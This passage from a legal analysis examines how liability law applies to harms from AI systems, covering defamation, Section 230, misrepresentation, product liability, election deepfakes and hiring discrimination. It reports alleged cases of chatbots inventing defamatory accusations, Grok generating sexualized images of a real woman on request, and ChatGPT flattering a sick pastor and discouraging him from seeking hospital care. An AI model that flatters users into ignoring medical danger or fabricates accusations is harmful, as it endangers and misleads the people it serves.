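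Those are Wolf River's own figures, and it will have to show that the Overviews caused the losses, rather than something else such as a bad year for solar sales. But it has named contracts and customers who gave their reasons, and it appears to be a private plaintiff that need not prove actual malice. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court, a venue large companies generally prefer to avoid, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. Google had thirty days from when it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake, but it acted almost three months after receiving the letter claiming $24.7 million.

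A plaintiff doesn't always need to show a financial loss, such as a lost contract. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damages but accepts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says he has received death threats and fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he never committed. Adams found these allegations sufficient at the dismissal stage. Because the claim also survived under Delaware law, she didn't have to choose between the two states' rules.

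The contractor can point to one lost job. He would need the homeowner to testify that she hired someone else because of the chatbot's answer, which is plausible if she tells him that was the reason. Most customers who read something alarming about a tradesman never call him.

### Section 230 and a model's own words

When a person posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour usually can't sue the network. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content "provided by another information content provider". The neighbour can still sue the person who wrote the post.

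Courts have applied this protection broadly. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended Hamas material to users likely to be interested in it. A federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred the claims, because arranging and recommending other people's posts is part of what a publisher does. Another appeals court took a different view of TikTok's recommendations in 2024, so platforms can no longer rely on this defense everywhere.

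Plaintiffs usually can't get around Section 230 by changing the name of the claim. In a suit against Snap, Apple and Verizon over material that one man had created, the plaintiff alleged negligence, failure to warn and defective design, among other things. Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* reports that the court barred the claims because each was based on the companies letting the man's material circulate.

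A statement invented by a chatbot is different because there may be no other content provider. As far as the complaint shows, no web page said the attorney general had sued Wolf River, so the sentence seems to have come from Google's system. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer maintain that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, according to the description of their podcast episode, the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026). Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled.

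In *Bouck*, a case involving AI-generated advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the decision came on a motion to dismiss, doesn't bind other courts, and may never be affirmed on appeal.

The protection probably depends on how much the model added. If the model copies a defamatory blog post word for word, the company can argue that the blogger provided the content. The company has a weaker argument when the model turns an allegation into a court finding, as Grybniak alleges, and hardly any when the model makes up the whole accusation. A company might also argue that the user helped create the answer by asking leading questions, which could matter if the user set out to make the chatbot defame someone.

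Companies may also want to claim that the First Amendment protects the output as speech. Many states let defendants seek early dismissal of suits aimed at speech on public issues, and Vu finds it notable that neither OpenAI in *Walters* nor Google in the Wolf River case used such a law. It would be awkward for a company to claim the words as its own protected speech under these laws and then argue under Section 230 that somebody else provided them.

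### Fabricated sexual images

An AI-generated image can harm a person even without any accompanying text. In January 2026, a woman filed a proposed class action in federal court in California against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. She alleges that Grok used photographs she had posted of herself on X to produce sexualized fake images. *Doe v. xAI* includes a defamation claim on the theory that the images falsely implied that she and other women had really been photographed that way. In February, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described the case as in its earliest stages.

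The defamation theory works only if viewers believe the image is real. People who see it beneath a public request to undress the woman in the photograph know it is fake, as do those who read a label identifying it as AI-generated. She may be just as humiliated, but the image conveys nothing false about her to those viewers. A disclaimer could therefore defeat the defamation claim without reducing her injury.

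Other claims fit fabricated images better. Most states recognize some right to control the use of one's likeness, although many limit it to commercial uses. A victim can also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress if the conduct was outrageous and the distress severe, even if no viewer believed the picture was real. This claim is most promising against the user who requested the image, because he chose the victim and knew what he was making. A victim who sued the developer would have to show that the company itself acted intentionally or recklessly.

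Some legislatures have created claims specifically for these images. California lets the person depicted sue someone who knowingly makes and shares a sexually explicit fake of her without consent, and she can ask for statutory damages. But a law limited to nudity and sexual acts may not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, and the complaint against xAI includes images that are merely revealing. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate fakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't give victims a right to sue.

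Section 230 is probably less of an obstacle to a plaintiff suing xAI than to one suing a website that only hosts pictures, because Grok made the images. xAI could still reply that a user supplied the photograph and the instruction. The plaintiff has a stronger argument on fault than in a case about hallucinated text, where OpenAI could say that nobody knows how to stop a language model from ever inventing facts. An image generator that undresses a real woman on request has done what the user asked, and she could argue that the developer should have made it refuse.

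## Wrong information that a user relies on

The airline traveller loses $600 because of what a chatbot tells her about her own ticket. Unlike the contractor, who loses work because of what a chatbot tells other people about him, she suffers no harm to her reputation, so defamation law doesn't help her. Her natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers people who suffer a loss by acting on information that someone carelessly got wrong.

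### Duty, falsehood, reliance and loss

The traveller would have to prove that the airline owed her a duty to take care over what it told her, that its statement was false or misleading, and that it was careless in making the statement, for example by never checking the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules. She would also have to prove that she reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Her claim would fail if she had read the real rules beforehand or would have bought the same ticket anyway.

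Courts are reluctant to recognize a duty over purely economic loss partly because such losses can spread much more widely than the injuries from a car accident. A careless statement can mislead anyone who reads it. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong tax deadline and each pays a $300 penalty. The error costs them $3 million in total, and the company could not have known beforehand how many people would act on it or how much each would lose. Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a similar reason in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), when New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable in negligence to a lender that had relied on a balance sheet they had certified for a client. Courts also reason that people who do business together can decide by contract who bears a financial loss.

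Negligent misrepresentation is an exception to this reluctance, and courts keep it narrow by considering how close the relationship was between the speaker and the listener. An accountant who answers a client's question owes the client a duty of care, but a publisher usually owes no such duty to its readers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited two examples in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about a mushroom guide. Investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications from Standard & Poor's could not recover their losses, and the *Wall Street Journal* was not liable for describing some corporate bonds inaccurately.

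### An airline and its own customer

A claim of this kind succeeded in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The chatbot there answered that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

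Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, and that it had been careless. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since the airline had not explained why customers should trust one page of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

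Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, although the real policy offered it only to people who applied before travelling.

The decision carries little authority elsewhere. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial in a mailing list message, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, in his blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the decision as a small step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools.

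It was also an easy case. Air Canada knew its own fare rules, so it could have checked the chatbot's answers with little effort. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the claim was for only C$880. By the same reasoning, the invented traveller would probably win against her airline.

Her claim would be harder to win if she had instead asked a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT about the airline's rules. OpenAI doesn't set the fares, and it can't easily check every business's policies. She could argue that a chatbot is more like an adviser than a newspaper, because it composes an answer for one person and often has information about her plans. That is a reasonable argument, especially if she pays for a subscription. But accepting it could expose OpenAI to claims from hundreds of millions of users, the kind of open-ended liability that worried Cardozo.

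### The poisonous mushrooms

A plaintiff with a physical injury avoids the rule on economic loss, but courts have also been reluctant to impose liability for dangerous information. In 1988, two mushroom hunters used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and neither written nor edited the text. The district court ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment in 1991.

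The judges reasoned that a book's paper and print can be a product, but its ideas cannot. They feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The plaintiffs proposed limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges did not think they could draw a clear line between those books and books that give other kinds of advice.

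The plaintiffs had a better argument based on aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The judges compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Both sides in an AI case can use this reasoning, because a chatbot is software that people use as a tool, but it produces sentences much like those in the mushroom guide.

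The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. Putnam also had no duty to warn readers that the guide might be incomplete, since it would have had to check the text to know what warning to give. But the judges accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, citing a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine was liable for a defective product that it had examined and given its seal.

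Putnam distributed somebody else's text, whereas an AI developer trains the system that composes the answers and can test it before release. In that respect the developer is more like the book's author, and the court did not decide what the author owed the mushroom hunters. A developer that advertises its medical safeguards might also have taken on a duty, as *Good Housekeeping* did.

### When a chatbot is a product

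In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed whether Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, was a product. The defendants argued that it was a service.

The judge agreed that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products, but noted that courts disagree about whether apps are products. One court found Facebook more like a service, while another allowed product liability claims over the design of social media platforms. She also discussed a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design, not any idea it conveyed.

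The judge applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to exclude indecent content, all of which are design choices.

It is less clear how this applies to wrong information. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the harm seems to come from an idea, as it did in the mushroom case. But the judge also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". A court could say this about almost any bad answer, since a better system would have given a different one, and the exclusion for ideas would then rarely apply.

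The judge also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. That ruling could matter in cases about bad advice, because the Ninth Circuit relied partly on First Amendment values when it refused to make publishers check the accuracy of their books.

The ruling has limits. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the 2026 settlement ended the case. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the judge refused in July 2025 to allow an immediate appeal. Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to chatbots. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* is more sceptical and suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false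 hope.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination involve deaths (Volokh, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both rulings concern procedure and leave open whether ChatGPT is a product. A legislature could also settle that question by defining "product".

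### The pastor and his recliner

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, over medical advice from ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). OpenAI says that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. A family had already sued over ChatGPT's advice about drugs after an overdose, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports, although The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes Winters's suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

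Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) gives only a pastor's side of the events. He had been asking ChatGPT about his health for months when he became dizzy on June 4, 2025. Four days later, another dizzy spell forced him to abandon a sermon. ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It also suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. On July 13, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs.

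He makes no claim for negligent misrepresentation. His lawyers rely mainly on product liability and negligence, probably because these let them attack how OpenAI built ChatGPT instead of the accuracy of individual sentences.

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The pastor objects to ChatGPT's flattery, its human manner and its memory of his beliefs and symptoms. He says OpenAI should have made ChatGPT end conversations during medical emergencies, and points out that it already refuses some requests for copyrighted material.

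His best evidence may be a change in ChatGPT's answers over time, because a pattern across hundreds of messages looks more like a design problem than one false sentence does. In October 2024, an answer about numbness in his thigh included advice to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

OpenAI can argue that health information is also useful. According to the complaint itself, more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice, and refusing to answer them could also do harm. The complaint cites a study in which ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies, but OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, so the study is only indirect evidence about the model the pastor used. The complaint's paragraph on what consumers expect concerns "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which were not the pastor's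 problem.

His lawyers also try to make OpenAI prove that it was not careless, by arguing that it broke two California laws on medical licensing. One took effect only in January 2026, after his illness. The other forbids practising medicine without a licence, and it applies only if a court accepts that OpenAI was practising medicine when its chatbot answered his questions.

**Causation.** The pastor's doctors concluded that the clots developed because he moved too little. But he says dizziness made it hard to move around at home, so OpenAI could argue that he would have stayed in the recliner anyway.

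He can argue instead that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, a hospital might have found them in time. This argument fits poorly with the first theory, because clots already present in early June could not have come from his later weeks in the recliner. Emergency medics had also examined him after the interrupted sermon and said he appeared stable. He will probably need a medical expert to show that more movement or an earlier hospital visit would have prevented the emergency.

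The pastor told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. A jury could decide that he should have listened to the people around him. California law would then reduce his award by his share of the fault. If a court instead applied the law of North Carolina, where he last served as a pastor, his negligence could bar his negligence claims.

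His answer is that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore good advice. According to the complaint, it called his choice to stay home "incredibly brave" and said that most people, including "well-meaning church members", did not understand it. If the flattery was a design defect, that defect partly caused his refusal to listen. He could also argue that OpenAI should have expected this kind of reliance. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* cites a survey in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check their symptoms, and a third of those said they would skip or delay care if it told them care was unnecessary.

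Some of the most striking messages in the complaint, including those about avoiding a rehabilitation programme, came after the embolism. They may show how ChatGPT tended to respond to him, but they can't have caused his injury.

### Warnings and terms of use

ChatGPT carried a label telling users that it could make mistakes and that they should check important information. The pastor argues that OpenAI should have warned him specifically about medical advice. Whether it had to depends partly on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Manufacturers must warn about known dangers in their products, but the Ninth Circuit required no warning from the publisher of the mushroom guide.

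He must also show that a better warning would have changed what he did. As the judge in Garcia's case explained, a failure-to-warn claim in Florida fails if the plaintiff didn't read the warning on the product or already knew the danger. The pastor repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he didn't need medical help, which suggests he knew it could be wrong. But a general warning may have little effect when the chatbot confidently reassures the user each time he expresses doubt. A warning that appeared when he said he couldn't walk would have been much harder to ignore.

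Warnings can also make reliance less reasonable, as they did for Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*. How much a warning matters depends on what the user would have to do to check the answer. Riehl had the real court complaint in front of him, while Moffatt would have had to compare two parts of the same airline's website. A patient can't check a diagnosis without the medical knowledge he was asking the chatbot for.

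Terms of use can go further and limit what a company owes even if it was careless. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Low, writing on the same mailing list as Hedley, asked whether such terms would have been enforceable against a consumer anyway. American courts are generally more willing to enforce terms that limit liability for financial loss than terms that excuse bodily injury, so the terms are probably a greater obstacle to the traveller's claim than to the pastor's.

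A company can also use its terms to forbid a risky use. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its policies on October 29, 2025, to bar users from seeking personalized medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The change came too late to warn the pastor. OpenAI could argue that later users broke the rules by asking for such advice, but a jury may not be sympathetic, since the company launched ChatGPT Health the following January.

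## Misinformation that harms the public at large

The traveller and the pastor can each say how a chatbot's wrong answer harmed them. Individual harm is much harder to identify in the case of the fake phone message that gave voters in the invented county the wrong election date. Everyone in the county shares the loss of an election they can trust, including those who never got the message.

### An injury that everyone shares

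A tort claim compensates a particular person for a particular loss. The nearest thing to a tort against the public is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone has, such as the right to use a highway. But a private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it harms her differently from everybody else. A driver who crashes into an illegal roadblock can sue, but a driver who takes the same detour as everyone else cannot. A resident who complains that a fake message made the election less trustworthy is in the second driver's position, because everyone else suffered the same harm.

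A negligence claim would target the company whose software cloned the official's voice, since whoever faked the message did so deliberately. The plaintiff would have to argue that the company owed a duty of care to every voter in the county, for a loss that is neither physical nor financial. Courts that refuse to hold accountants liable to everyone who reads a balance sheet are unlikely to accept this argument.

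Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose the message reached 8,000 people, and 600 fewer people voted than at the previous election. Bad weather or a dull contest could explain part of the drop. A researcher might compare turnout among recipients with turnout among similar people who didn't get the message, and estimate that it kept 200 voters at home. That estimate would be good evidence of harm, but it wouldn't identify the 200 or show how they would have voted. It is harder still to isolate the effect of one false post on a voter who has seen hundreds of them over several months.

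American free-speech law also protects many political falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied that decision to election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). California argued that falsehoods meant to manipulate voters cause a legally recognized harm. Mendez replied that under *Alvarez*, an intent to deceive and manipulate is not enough to remove constitutional protection.

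The First Amendment does not protect defamation or fraud. But a defamation plaintiff must have been harmed herself, and a fraud plaintiff must have relied on the lie and been injured by it. According to Mendez, exceptions to the First Amendment typically require proof of a specific or tangible harm, or of a material benefit to the speaker. The lack of an identifiable victim is therefore a problem under both tort law and the Constitution.

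### Why larger damages would not help

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, writes that using AI to spread misinformation or interfere with elections is unlikely to give rise to a liability claim, and that other policies may be needed. He calls such harms legally noncompensable. This concession is more telling because he describes himself as about as optimistic as anyone about liability for AI.

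A disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause practically noncompensable harm, because many of the victims' families would have valid claims but nobody could pay them all. Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages to address that problem. Neither would help the county, because a court dismisses an invalid claim before it considers damages. Strict liability wouldn't help the county either.

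Sometimes a person with a valid claim can in effect sue on the public's behalf. If a fake recording portrays a candidate confessing to bribery, she can sue for defamation, and a large award might deter others from making fakes. The official imitated in the county message might have a claim over the use of his voice. But any money would go to him, not to the voters, and if the message had used an invented voice, even he would have no claim.

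Weil also mentions that liability does less to deter governments, because many are immune from suit and officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. A foreign government that spread fake recordings before an election would have little reason to worry about damages.

### A wrong deadline from a chatbot

A voter who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date has suffered an individual loss, so her legal claim looks stronger than the public's. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that a chatbot can easily give the date for the wrong year or state because registration deadlines and mail ballot procedures differ between states and localities and change with each election.

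Chatbots made many mistakes about the November 2026 elections. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *Washington Post* reporters asked six popular chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. These errors about races and candidates show that chatbots are weak on election questions, but not how often they get deadlines wrong.

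Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she can register to vote until October 13, when the real deadline is October 6. She tries to register on October 12, and the clerk turns her away. She has saved the conversation and can easily show that she acted on it, so few plaintiffs in this area would have better evidence of causation.

It is much less clear what she could sue for. The answer didn't defame her. Negligent misrepresentation generally covers financial loss, and hers is little more than a bus fare. Her main loss is her vote, which has no market price. Establishing a duty of care would also be as hard for her as for a traveller who asks ChatGPT about an airline's fares. The company would say she could have checked the date on the state's website.

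Her best argument on duty might come from the company's own publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, though the *Post* found that these didn't prevent significant errors. She could argue that such a company has taken on a duty, as *Good Housekeeping* did. But even if a court agreed, her damages would be tiny. If the county election office had run the chatbot, her case would be more like the one against Air Canada, though the office might be immune from suit.

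The *Post* also found that many errors came from websites that seemed to have been made with AI's help. A chatbot that relies on such a site repeats its mistakes, and other sites may then copy the chatbot. This is a small example of how public knowledge can deteriorate even when no single page does enough damage to justify a lawsuit.

### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

A statute can give voters a claim that the common law does not. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The political consultant Steve Kramer had made the recording with AI. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that they could not vote in November if they voted in the primary. The caller ID showed a number associated with a former chair of the state's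 Democratic Party, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case summary by Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs.

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three individual voters sued Kramer and three companies that had helped deliver the calls, but not the maker of the AI tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters had realized that the caller wasn't Biden and had voted in the primary. A misrepresentation claim would have failed because the voters neither believed the message nor lost anything by it.

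Their lawyers relied on four statutory provisions under which making or sending such a call can itself be the wrong.

| Provision | What it forbids | Basic damages for each voter |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to | None sought |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | $500 |
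| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a | Sending a prerecorded political message without saying who is behind it and who paid | $1,000 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-b | Knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a political call | $1,000 |

These amounts come to $2,500 per voter. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended tripling this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Kramer hadn't dialled the numbers himself, but he was responsible for the companies that did so for him. The Center Square reports that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendations and entered judgment in November 2025. The plaintiffs had already settled with the three companies.

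The League had enough at stake to sue because helping people to vote is one of its core functions, and it had spent money and staff time telling voters that the message was false. It received no damages but won a permanent injunction. Saint-Marc reasoned that money couldn't compensate voters for further interference with their rights, so the court should forbid it. She found a general order to obey the four provisions too vague and instead listed specific prohibited conduct, including election robocalls that attribute statements to a person without that person's consent.

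The case is a weaker precedent than the result suggests. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true without a trial. Courts also disagree about whether private individuals can sue under section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed that they could without deciding the question. If they can't, enforcing that section is up to the federal government. Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he won't pay the $22,500, pointing out that a jury had acquitted him of criminal charges over the same calls. The acquittal didn't block the civil suit, which required less proof.

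Voters in the invented county could try the same approach. If the message went to their home phones without their consent, federal law would entitle each of them to $500, and up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A claim under the Voting Rights Act is less certain because a wrong date deceives people without obviously threatening or coercing them. The voters would also have to find out who sent the message.

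These payments have little to do with what anyone lost. A voter who laughed at the call and voted anyway gets as much as one who stayed at home. The advantage is that the amounts add up without anyone having to measure the effect on the election. If the nearly 10,000 New Hampshire calls had gone to different people and each recipient had won $7,500, Kramer would have owed almost $75 million, but only three voters sued.

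The robocall provisions also cover only telephone calls, so they wouldn't have applied if Kramer had posted the recording on a social network. They don't help the woman with the wrong deadline either, because she started the conversation and nobody meant to deceive her. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) classifies the New Hampshire case as consumer protection. That classification fits, because two of the three damages claims would have been available against a dishonest campaign that used a recording of a human impersonator.

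 The remaining one, for misrepresenting the origin of a call, doesn't depend on AI either.

### What courts have done to election deepfake laws

Some states have tried to regulate election deepfakes wherever they appear. California's AB 2839, passed in September 2024, banned deceptive AI-altered content about candidates, election officials and voting equipment in the months around an election. It addressed the lack of an obvious plaintiff by letting anyone who received such content sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

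Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law. Mendez blocked it in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the New Hampshire calls, and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But because the law restricted political speech based on its content, the state also had to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that it hadn't.

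Defamation law limits plaintiffs to people who have actually been harmed, whereas AB 2839 let almost anyone sue. Mendez called this the most significant way in which the law went beyond the traditional exceptions to free speech, and he feared that malicious lawsuits would silence legitimate speakers. Letting almost anyone sue therefore solved the tort problem of finding a plaintiff, but it made the law harder to defend on constitutional grounds.

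He also objected that the law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not those that helped one. The law was vague as well, because the same video can anger some voters and please others. When he asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position.

Other states have had similar trouble. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on "materially deceptive" election media because it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Montana's 2025 law applied to deceptive AI content in the 60 days before an election (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). The dispute concerned campaign material showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons. A federal judge blocked the law in September 2026 (Charles, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against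 AI Deepfakes*, 2026).

Minnesota's political deepfake ban is still in force because a federal appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026. The court refused because the state legislator challenging the ban had waited 16 months to ask, not because it approved the ban's substance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

A separate California law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it. California appealed in September 2025. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running case summary by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes a March 2026 brief defending the AB 2655 ruling. The Ninth Circuit covers California, Hawaii and Montana, so a decision by that court on a law like AB 2839 could change the legal position in all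 three states.

Mendez suggested some narrower laws that might survive. A state could limit liability to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. It could also allow only harmed candidates to sue. A law about voting procedures would fit the invented county message well, because an election date is easy to check and is not a matter of political opinion. It would not cover most political disinformation. Applying it to a chatbot's accidental error would be harder to justify, and developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse election questions, including those they usually get right.

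### Fines and labels

A government agency can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, or about $600 a call, and no voter had to show a loss. The fine was more than 250 times what the three voters won. But Kramer has refused to pay either the fine or the voters' judgment, so a public penalty doesn't guarantee payment either.

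The First Amendment also applies to public enforcement. Removing private lawsuits from AB 2839 would have answered one of Mendez's objections but not the others, and it would have left officials to decide which campaign's falsehoods to pursue. The case against Kramer was easier to defend under the First Amendment because the commission penalized him for using false caller ID to defraud and harm voters, not for expressing a political view.

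Requiring a label on AI content compels speech, even though disclosure rules seem milder because they let people speak as long as they add the label. AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen in many of the challengers' videos. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that such a disclaimer would "kill the joke". California's narrower rule, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI use in their advertisements, remained law after the October 2024 ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

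Labels also have a practical weakness, because someone who fakes an official's voice to keep people from voting won't add one. A disclosure rule can still make a case easier to prove. In New Hampshire, the plaintiffs could establish one violation just by showing that the recording didn't say who had paid for it.

Mendez preferred fact-checking and public education. California's expert warned that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, a chatbot that can itself make mistakes.

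A legislature could address wrong deadlines by requiring chatbots to link to the official election website whenever a user asks how or when to vote. The woman who tried to register on October 12 could then have found the right date by following the link. A link is far less intrusive than a label covering the screen, though a developer could still challenge the requirement as compelled speech.

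## Discrimination by automated decision systems

The voters had no claim because tort law doesn't recognize what they lost as an injury. The 56-year-old woman whom thirty employers rejected within hours is in a better position only because legislatures have passed statutes for people like her, since an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail.

A rejected applicant's lost wages are pure economic loss, and courts do not generally require employers to take reasonable care over a stranger's job application. A private employer in the United States may reject an applicant for a bad reason, or for no reason, unless a statute forbids it. The developer of the screening tool is even less likely to owe the applicant a duty, since it has never dealt with her. Breach is also a problem, because the tool may give older applicants low scores by doing exactly what the employers wanted, which was to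 find people who resemble their current staff.

Three federal anti-discrimination statutes avoid these problems. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability.

### Intent and effect

Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. For example, a manager might set the software to reject everyone over 50. Disparate impact is an unequal effect that the defendant can't justify, whether or not it was intended. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact as a basis for liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept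 out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps, and the burden of proof moves between the two sides.

1. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Judge Rita Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), applied this test to hiring software.
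2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A typing test for typists would pass.
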